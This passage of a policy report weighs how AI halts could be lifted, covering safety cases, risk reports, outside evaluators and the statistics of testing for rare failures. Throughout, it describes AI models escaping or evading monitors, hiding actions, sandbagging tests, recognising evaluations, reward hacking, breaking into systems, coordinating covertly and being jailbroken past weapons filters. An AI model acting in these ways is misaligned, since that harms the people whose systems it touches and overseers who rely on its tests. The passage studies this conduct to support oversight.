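The 2015 wording is more careful in two ways. It applies to each proposed use separately, so society could accept editing to prevent a fatal disease and reject editing for height. It also recommends revisiting the question regularly as knowledge and public attitudes change (quoted in *Human Germline Gene Editing Holds Great Promise, Dire Possibilities*). But the organizers could not enforce any of it, and they did not name anyone to decide when a consensus existed.

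In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The organizers of the second summit, which opened days later, condemned the experiment but also called for a path toward responsible clinical trials. Their criteria included medical need, independent oversight and attention to effects on society, but not broad societal consensus. So within three years one scientist had ignored the condition and the next organizing committee had loosened it. A third summit in 2023 still concluded that editing inheritable genes was unacceptable for the time being.

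### Why some halts ended

| Halt | What would end it | Who decides | What the work produced | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial whaling, from 1986 | Scientific review, then new catch limits | Governments, by a three-quarters majority | A tested formula for safe limits | In force after 40 years |
| New nuclear plants in California, from 1976 | A demonstrated and federally approved way to dispose of waste | The state energy commission, unless either house of the Legislature objects | A federal repository design without a license | In force after 50 years |
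| Golden Rice and Bt eggplant, from 2024 | Proof of safety and legal compliance | The Court of Appeals, under Supreme Court review | Assessments and field trials that did not satisfy the court | In force in December 2025 |
| Silicone implants, from 1992 | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | The FDA | Disease studies and long-term data on patients | Ended in 2006, with follow-up studies |
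| Gain-of-function funding, from 2014 | A new government policy | The US government | An analysis of risks and benefits, and a review framework | Ended in 2017; new restrictions ordered in 2025 |
| Germline editing statement, 2015 | Safety and broad societal consensus | Nobody named | Laboratory research, and one condemned experiment | Still judged unacceptable in 2023 |

A condition that specifies a test, a judge and a procedure does not guarantee that a halt will end. The implant restriction and California's law both had all three, but the restriction ended and the law is still in force decades later. The pause on virus research had no scientific test, and it ended soonest.

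The outcomes may have depended more on who had to act. The implant makers badly wanted approval, could pay for the missing studies, and had to convince only one agency. The government could end the virus pause by finishing its own policy. In California, the companies that might want to build can't meet the condition themselves, and federal officials have little reason to hurry for California's sake. A new catch limit for whales needs the votes of governments that oppose whaling on any terms. In the Philippines, the agencies that must prove the crops safe had already approved them.

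Whaling is the only clear case of a halt that continued after scientists had finished the work it required. Opponents say the condition was changed after it had been met. Defenders can reply that some governments had doubted from the start whether whaling was acceptable, and that a formula for catch limits could never have resolved that doubt. Both have a point, because the clause mentioned only science, although the vote was also based on ethics. Many supporters of an AI halt worry about jobs or concentrated power as well as safety. If they leave those reasons out of the lifting condition, the halt may continue even after developers meet it. The demand for public buy-in is vague, but it at least puts a political reason in writing.

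These five well-known cases are not a random sample. People remember a halt that has lasted 50 years more easily than one that ended quietly in a few months. Scientists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and let most resume the next year under containment rules. Europe's halt on genetically modified crops ended after Europe adopted rules on labelling and tracing. With these two cases added, four of seven halts would have ended instead of two of five, and new rules would look like a more common reason for ending a halt than proof of safety.

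A small set of cases also makes it easy to find meaningless patterns. Suppose two of the five legal halts share a trait, such as having a single agency in charge, that has no effect on how long halts last. There are ten ways to choose two cases from five, so the trait would have a one in ten chance of matching the two halts that ended. Someone who checked ten unrelated traits of this kind would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one perfect match. The explanation about who had to act could easily be such a match, since it came from looking at the same five cases.

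The causation may also be reversed. Lawmakers may find it easier to write a clear condition when most people already expect the activity to resume, as they did with implants, and harder when many hope it never will.

California's halt shows that a precise condition doesn't guarantee an end, and the virus pause shows that a halt can end without any finding that the activity is safe. A halt on superintelligence with the condition "solve the critical alignment problems" could also last for decades because nobody knows how to meet it, so California is probably the more worrying precedent for developers. The virus pause should worry the halt's supporters, because a government under commercial pressure could write a policy, declare the condition met and let training resume.

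## Safety cases, risk reports and outside review of AI

If a halt on AI required developers to prove that a model was safe, they would probably submit most of their evidence to the regulator as a safety case or a risk report. A safety case is a structured argument that a model is safe for one stated use and setting. A risk report rates how much risk remains from each of several dangers, and often covers several models. AI companies already write both about their own models, and outsiders have begun to review them.

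### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that a model will not copy itself off the company's computers. The simplest argument is that the model can't do it.

| Part | In this invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | M cannot copy itself to computers outside the company |
| Setting | M works as a coding agent on the company's servers for the next six months, with internet access but no administrator passwords |
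| Argument | M would have to reach the files that store it, send them past the network's limits and start them running elsewhere. If it fails at any step, it stays where it is |
| Evidence | Testers built a copy of the network and gave M hints and plenty of time. In 200 attempts it never reached the files |
| Unresolved doubts | Better tools might help M succeed, M may have failed on purpose, and a person might supply the missing step |

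Because M must complete every step, the testers only need to show that it fails at one, and they can concentrate on the hardest. This works only if M has no way around that step. If M could persuade an employee to copy the files, showing that it can't reach them by itself would prove little. The evidence also covers only the stated setting. If the company gives M an administrator password in the third month, the company needs new tests.

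Suppose the company's next model, N, reaches the files in 30 of 200 attempts. The developer can no longer argue that N lacks the ability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes two other arguments that AI safety cases typically use. A control argument is that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it, and an alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to try.

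To support a control argument, testers could order N to escape and count how often the company's monitors catch it. If 30 of 200 attempts reach the files and the monitors stop 27 of those, 3 get through, or 1.5 percent of all attempts. That figure depends on how well the test imitates a real attempt. A model with its own plan might wait until the monitors were off, which a model obeying testers has no reason to do.

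To support an alignment argument, testers check whether N tries to escape without being asked to. Good behavior is reassuring only if N would behave the same way outside a test, and models can sometimes recognize tests.

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, Anthropic argued that its experience with earlier models and its training methods gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that its tests had found none. It also argued that the model was not capable enough to undermine those tests. The alignment argument still depends on an inability argument, because the developer must show that the model can't hide what it would do, even though it no longer has to show that the model can't do harm.

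That gets harder as models improve. In its April 2026 assessment of the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported seeing a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks. In rare cases, earlier versions of the model had actively concealed what they were doing. The company still rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than before.

A real safety case has many more parts than the invented one. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, a member of the team that built Anthropic's first case describes the method. The team listed the critical actions a model would have to take before a catastrophe, such as tampering with safety experiments or stealing its own files. It then assembled a few dozen small claims to try to rule out each action.

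### Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second periodic risk report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page report covers the models the company had by July 15. One was Model 2, an internal system that appeared stronger than anything Anthropic had released and that the company did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report deals with misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic rated none of these risks above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

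For misalignment, Anthropic listed eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotaged safety research, hidden flaws in code and a model that escapes and runs on its own. It divided the risk into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations (pervasive), and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances (context-dependent). It then broke each kind into three factors:

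risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × harm it would cause × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The total is the sum over the three kinds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure the factors. The company described them in words such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, so nobody can multiply them to check the result. Mowshowitz also responds to the eight claims behind the rating.

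| Anthropic's claim | Mowshowitz's response |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly | Probably true for now, but a model that was good at it could hide this in tests |
| 2. Known misalignment will cause little expected harm | Reasonable if only active, catastrophic harm counts |
| 3. Severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about is very unlikely | Agrees, but finds some of the arguments weak |
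| 4. Expected harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment is low | Probably true, but it rests on little more than the company's experience |
| 5. Safeguards are likely to limit harm from known and context-dependent misalignment | Doubts that the company would catch a model in time |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to limit harm from pervasive misalignment | Disagrees, because a company is unlikely to limit something it has failed to detect |
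| 7. The eight routes are a sufficient list | Disagrees, because the real danger may be something nobody listed |
| 8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low | Not obvious, but a reasonable guess |

Anthropic conceded that if the first claim is false, many of the others fail too. The evidence for that claim is that the models do badly when tested on disguising their actions and on reasoning without writing it down. However, a model that could act covertly might deliberately do badly on these tests.

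Anthropic concluded that its arguments probably still supported the "very low" rating it had given in February, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had by late September reported four cases of unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

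These incidents cast particular doubt on the fifth claim, which assumes that a misaligned model would be caught. In a letter to the company, Rep. Casar's office wrote that the earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic did not begin searching its records until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar sponsors the superintelligence bill, so he is not a neutral critic, but the dates in the letter come from the company's own reply.

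Anthropic later judged the models' behavior in the incidents to be misaligned but narrow, because they never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given. In one incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers edited the record to make this more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and attacked anyway. These findings are some evidence against a hidden long-term plan, and also evidence that the model's belief in a simulation was not the only reason it attacked.

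Anthropic's monitoring of how its own staff use the models also has gaps. One automated monitor reads the models' written reasoning for most internal users, and another checks a quarter of the sessions in which a common coding agent might do something consequential. A second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers then read about 50 sessions a week. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tried to defeat this system and found new weaknesses, none as severe as the ones Anthropic already knew about. Mowshowitz first took this as good news, then realized it meant the known weaknesses were worse.

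Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company retroactively raised a risk rating because of the gap. A regulator who had relied on the original rating would have wrongly assumed that the filters were running.

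### The disputed early warning

The clearest disagreement between Anthropic and an outside reviewer concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats an automation-driven doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning. It plans to have stronger security, complete logs of its AI development and systematic alignment tests in place by the time its models reach that point.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Many of its older tests could no longer settle the question because the models scored close to the maximum. On a newer test, in which models try to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85 percent.

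The private version of the report was less confident. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), it gave a central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had read both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

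METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on a combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), with an interval of 1.4 to 2.4 by the same calculation.

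The threshold of 2 lies inside that range, so the data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Whether the safeguards are due now therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. They are due if Anthropic must prove that it is below the threshold, but Anthropic has more time if someone else must prove that it is above. A company that judges its own threshold can choose which rule to apply, and Anthropic published the answer that gives it more time.

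METR had been harsher about the previous report, in which Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took account of Anthropic's planned changes and still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. A regulator who has only a poor argument to go on can't tell whether its conclusion is right.

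### Promises to halt

While risk reports describe existing models, companies set out their plans for future ones in frontier safety frameworks, which name dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 grades.

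Among the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent; the median was 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved science. All twelve scored under 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero for committing to look for dangers nobody had identified yet.

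Stelling and colleagues think a company's framework should commit it to pausing development or deployment if it cannot achieve the required safeguards. Most companies write that they "may consider" such steps or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who would make the final decision. They also tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying in advance what those will be.

Even a firm promise to halt could be weak if it lets a company resume once it has specified its safeguards. The company could then end the halt by writing a document, much as the US government ended its pause on virus research by writing a policy. If the safeguards also had to work, they would need to be tested, and someone would have to decide what result was good enough.

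The grading involved judgment, and one of the graders, Siméon Campos, had helped write the risk management framework that the criteria came from. The researchers checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly.

Companies may also keep their promises vague to lower their risk of being fined for breaking them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

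Companies can also rewrite a framework when a model nears a threshold. Anthropic had changed the wording of its thresholds by August 2026, and Mowshowitz expects any leading company to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Mowshowitz would allow changes for good reasons but wants a much stricter standard for making them, especially when a decision is pending. Opponents of the whaling moratorium had the same complaint about the governments that kept adding conditions, but changes to an AI framework would favor going ahead.

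### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Since September 2026 the largest US developers have agreed to let more outsiders check their work. On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino describes its four layers:

- controls on a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
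- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms in much the same way.

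In early December the companies agreed that each would have an internal team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Each is also to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, when it should aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

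The accord also does not define what qualifications or independence auditors need, or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules, but under the accord as written, a company could keep its promise even if its auditor agreed to examine only a few safe topics or reviewed controls it had helped to design.

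Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that METR staff had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. Six of them have company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

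Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove confidential information from what METR publishes. METR may disclose that information was removed and whether its findings depend on it. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where it wrote that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

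Deeper access seems to make this problem worse, because as an evaluator learns more about how a company builds its models, more of the decisive evidence is likely to be a trade secret. In its own *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR found that, apart from stated exceptions, no other removed information had mattered to its conclusions.

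### How the documents would fare under the courts' tests

Anthropic's August report would do fairly well on specificity because it rests on tests of the things it describes, unlike the cancer monographs in the hormones case. The evidence is less specific when it would matter most for a halt, before Anthropic's staff start using a new model widely. At that point the company holds a shorter review that relies mostly or entirely on tests of earlier versions.

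Anthropic's reasoning is easier to follow than that in many of the assessments that tribunals have rejected. Mexico offered a database that nobody had analyzed, while Anthropic numbered its claims and said which ones it trusted less. But in the dispute over New Zealand's apples, the Appellate Body wanted officials to explain their intermediate judgments, and "our experience suggests this" would not satisfy it. Anthropic's ratings are also hard to reconcile. It thought its arguments might still support an overall rating of "very low", but in its eighth claim it rated the risk from deliberate misalignment alone as "low", and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The company could answer that the overall rating sets deliberate misalignment aside, but then the rating does not cover all the risk from misaligned models.

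A court might also object to what the report leaves out, as European judges did in the titanium dioxide case. Anthropic did not treat cyberattacks as a separate catastrophic danger, and its misalignment analysis excludes honest mistakes and careless code. Mowshowitz argues that much of the damage in OpenAI's July incident was incidental to the agents' goals, so an analysis focused on intentional harm could miss a similar incident.

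Even if the reasoning were perfect, the word "low" would not establish that the probability of danger is below 1 percent or any other threshold for lifting a halt.

METR's independence is harder to judge. Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in it and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its assessment but accepted free use of the company's models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges thinks accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

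A challenger would need only reasonable grounds to doubt METR's impartiality, as in the second hormones dispute. The challenger could point out that a METR employee helped test the monitoring that Anthropic's report relies on. However, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic twice on an important point, which counts in its favor.

### The case for self-assessment

Developers know their models best and cannot safely publish everything they know. Amodei also argues that detailed public risk analyses improve outside oversight and put pressure on other companies to match them. In the second pacing essay, Amodei describes telling recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in it.

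The August report is fairly good evidence for this view. In it, Anthropic disclosed the missing weapons filters, the gaps in its monitoring and an unreleased model. Mowshowitz had expected little from such reports but came to think them valuable. A company that faced a ban for every failure it admitted might write a less candid report.

Critics reply that candor doesn't give anyone the power to act on what a company admits. Gyges argues that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, had not asked for an outside review of the August report, though it could have. Readers also can't know what a company chose to leave out. METR found the difference between the public and private estimates of research speed only because Anthropic let it see both.

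For a conditional halt, the critics have the better argument. Voluntary reports tell the public more than it would otherwise know, but the decision to lift a halt needs a judge whom the developer can't dismiss. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, but those supervisors work for a government that can order a bank to stop, while METR can only publish its disagreement. Its review of the July models did not appear until November.

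## What testing can prove about rare AI failures

In the invented safety case, model M tried 200 times to reach the files that store it and never succeeded. If M's real chance of success were 1 in 100 per attempt, it would still fail all 200 attempts about 13 percent of the time, so the result is weaker evidence that M can't do it than a regulator might think. The same problem affects any condition for lifting a halt that relies on tests, because the failures people fear most are rare and a test may be too short to find them.

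### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that a system fails in one trial, where a failure is whatever harmful behavior the testers are looking for. Suppose the trials are independent, so that one result does not affect another, and representative, so that they resemble real use. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, testers set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

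(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it gives a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. A system with a failure rate above this bound would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The probability that the true rate is below the bound is not necessarily 95 percent, because it also depends on what else the testers know.

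By this rule, 3,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in a thousand, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million such runs. Whether either bound is low enough depends partly on how often the system runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million records of its models' evaluations, training and other internal work. Those records cover only part of one company's internal use, so they understate the total scale of use.

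| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound still allows in 481 million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 percent | 7.2 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 481,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 481 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | About 0.5 |

The real number of failures could be far lower, and most might be trivial. But even one failure of the kind a halt exists to prevent is too many. To keep the chance of any failure in N future runs below about 1 percent, p must be below 0.01/N. Showing that takes 3 ÷ (0.01/N), or 300N, clean trials, which is 300 tests for every future run.

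Two 1993 papers, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, described this limit for software that keeps aircraft flying. The usual target for such software is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a program meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one machine. Littlewood and Strigini also showed that if engineers start out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate, they can be only about 50% confident after a period without failures that the next period of the same length will pass without one.

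AI developers can at least run many tests at once. If a short test costs 10 cents, three million of them cost $300,000, which a large company can easily afford. Three million longer tests at $10 each would cost $30 million, which is more of a problem. For frontier AI, though, the assumptions behind the rule are probably a bigger obstacle than the price.

### Tests that do not resemble use

A failure rate depends on the mix of situations in which it was measured. Anthropic's search found no serious incidents beyond the four cases of unauthorized access it already knew about. Four in 481 million runs is about one in 120 million, but most of those runs may have given a model no chance to gain unauthorized access. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 runs in which a model might have had internet access, and there were three cases among them, or one in 47,000. The second rate is more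 than 2,500 times the first, so a developer that planned to give its models internet access would learn very little from the first.

Testers may also be looking for the wrong thing. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving. An automated classifier labeled 43 percent as overeagerness and only 6 percent as reward hacking, which means cheating to pass a check instead of doing the task. Nobody has verified the reports, and people choose what to complain about, so the collection can't show how often agents fail. But it suggests that a developer who tested only for cheating would miss much of what bothers users.

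Even a representative test is misleading if nobody notices the failures. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses an automated monitor to read models' reasoning and actions and label any cheating. It checked the monitor against cheating that people had found by hand, and treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. If a monitor catches half of all failures, a clean record over n tests bounds the true rate at about 6/n instead of 3/n. This correction is harder to make for a model that hides its failures, because the failures people have found by hand are probably the easiest to catch.

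### Failures that copies of a model share

Engineers once hoped to get around the limits of testing by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the others could outvote one that failed. Butler and Finelli objected that engineers could not assume the versions would fail independently. Copies of an AI model are much less likely to fail independently, because they are identical and often work together.

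*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. The agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, but 94 percent cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 percent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

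A developer who tested agents one at a time would therefore underestimate how often they cheat in teams. But if the developer tests them in teams, runs from the same network may not be independent. Suppose a developer has three million clean runs from networks of 256 agents and, at the extreme, either every agent in a network cheats or none does. The developer then has only about 11,700 independent trials, and the upper bound on the cheating rate is about 1 in 3,900 instead of one in a million. Vaid's results suggest that agents in a network don't behave that uniformly, but a developer would have to measure how closely their behavior is linked before claiming a bound of one in a million.

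Shared failures can also do more damage than independent ones at the same average rate, because people may be able to deal with a thousand agents failing on different days but not all at once. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had coordinated over several days on an unauthorized shared message board.

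### Models that change after testing

A test record applies to only one version of a system, and developers replace versions quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. (A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or services that the target relies on.) Another AI model simulated the whole setting, and AISI had switched off the filters that would normally block such attacks. The result shows what Astra would try in a simulation. It doesn't measure how often Astra would succeed in the world, but it is a good reason not to assume that an older model's clean record applies to a newer one.

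Repairs cause a similar difficulty. If testers find one failure in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. Most developers would fix the fault and test again, but the repaired model is a new system, so they can't simply add the old clean runs to the new ones. They also can't rely on the test that exposed the fault, because they chose the repair so that the model would pass it.

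More training may make a model less safe while its safety record improves. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyzes agents that earn a reward for finishing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Suppose an agent can finish only by breaking the rule, finishing earns 10 points, and the monitor catches 5 percent of violations, with a 100-point penalty for each. Breaking the rule earns 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 5 points on average, while obeying it earns nothing. If training makes the agent better at evading the monitor, so that only 2 percent of violations are caught, breaking the rule earns 8 points on average. The monitor could report fewer violations even if the agent broke the rule more often.

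Baum's argument is theoretical, and a developer could raise the penalty or improve the monitor. Baum thinks these changes help but lead to a contest that developers may have to win every time. An agent that can tell safety training from ordinary work could also learn to follow the rules only during safety training.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognize a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. The models did better on records of agents at work than on ordinary chats. These figures probably understate how well today's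 models can recognize tests, since they are much more capable.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found evidence that a model can behave differently because it recognizes a test, not just identify one when asked. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as withholding important information from a user. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. It took fewer covert actions when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognizing tests rather than from better values.

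Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99 percent of them. Only one clean run in a hundred is evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognize a test, so three million clean runs count as only 30,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000. If the model recognizes every test, more runs add no evidence about that behavior. A developer can make its tests more realistic, for example by replaying real work, but it would also need to estimate how many of them the model still recognizes.

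Models can also mistake reality for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did with the real internet. A model that behaves worse when it takes its environment to be simulated would look more dangerous in an obvious simulation than in ordinary use, so AISI's rates for Astra could be too high as well as too low.

### When people try to make a system fail

The rule of three assumes that failures happen by chance, but some users search for them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters that Anthropic had built to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on almost every question about such weapons. They set ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that worked.

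Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months without finding a universal jailbreak, though they did extract some harmful information. One apparent complete success relied on a mistake in how the company had installed the filters, which let through some text that the filters had flagged. A test of the filters alone would have missed that flaw.

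In a public demonstration in February 2025, Anthropic invited people to try to get its AI model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The safeguards held for five days. On the sixth and seventh days, four participants got detailed answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In total, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the demonstration.

This outcome doesn't contradict the first test. If the rule of three applied to hours of effort, 3,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would mean a rate of at most one per thousand hours, so up to 3.7 could be expected in the demonstration. The two tests also used different questions, and in the demonstration an automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, something a real attacker could not easily learn. The first test is good evidence that breaking the filters took a lot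 of effort, but poor evidence of how often they would fail in use, because once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it until the company repairs the filters.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a later version. No attack drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Paid testers had also failed to do this against an intermediate version, but experts outside the paid program succeeded, with considerable effort and automated tools.

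Comparing defenses is hard when successful attacks are rare. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on a new one. The new design's rate was less than half the older one's. But if the two designs were equally strong and the 15 weaknesses were spread at random across the attempts, the new design would have two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

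The choice of testers also matters. Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions to break AI models, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* that 1,179 of 4,508 participants succeeded at least once. A developer who hired five participants at random would have about a 22 percent chance of hiring only people who had never succeeded.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that one condition for relaxing a limit on AI might be that a capable system produces no harmful output in a test like Anthropic's. Under a strict reading of this condition, the filters would have failed in the first test. If the condition covered only universal jailbreaks, they would have passed, and the public demonstration could then have exposed the problem only after the limit had been relaxed.

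### Measuring how often agents cheat

Gray Swan's tracker also includes a reward hacking benchmark, which measures the share of runs in which 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent was asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

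In the December 2026 results, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent.

These figures are strong evidence that some models cheat often, since a test needs far fewer runs to reveal a common failure than to exclude a rare one. They also support the broad ranking, but the finer differences are less certain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private tests to developers.

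A model that never cheated in the 25 scenarios could still cheat in about 11 percent of similar ones (the 3/n shortcut gives 12). Running each scenario a thousand times would not help much, because the developer would learn more about those 25 scenarios and nothing about the others. In a decision about lifting a halt, the benchmark could show that a model is too unreliable to release, but not that it is safe enough.

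### Looking inside the model

The calculations so far rely only on counting a model's outputs. Interpretability researchers examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, to try to find out how it reaches that answer. If they understood why a model behaved well, they might be able to predict its behavior in untested situations.

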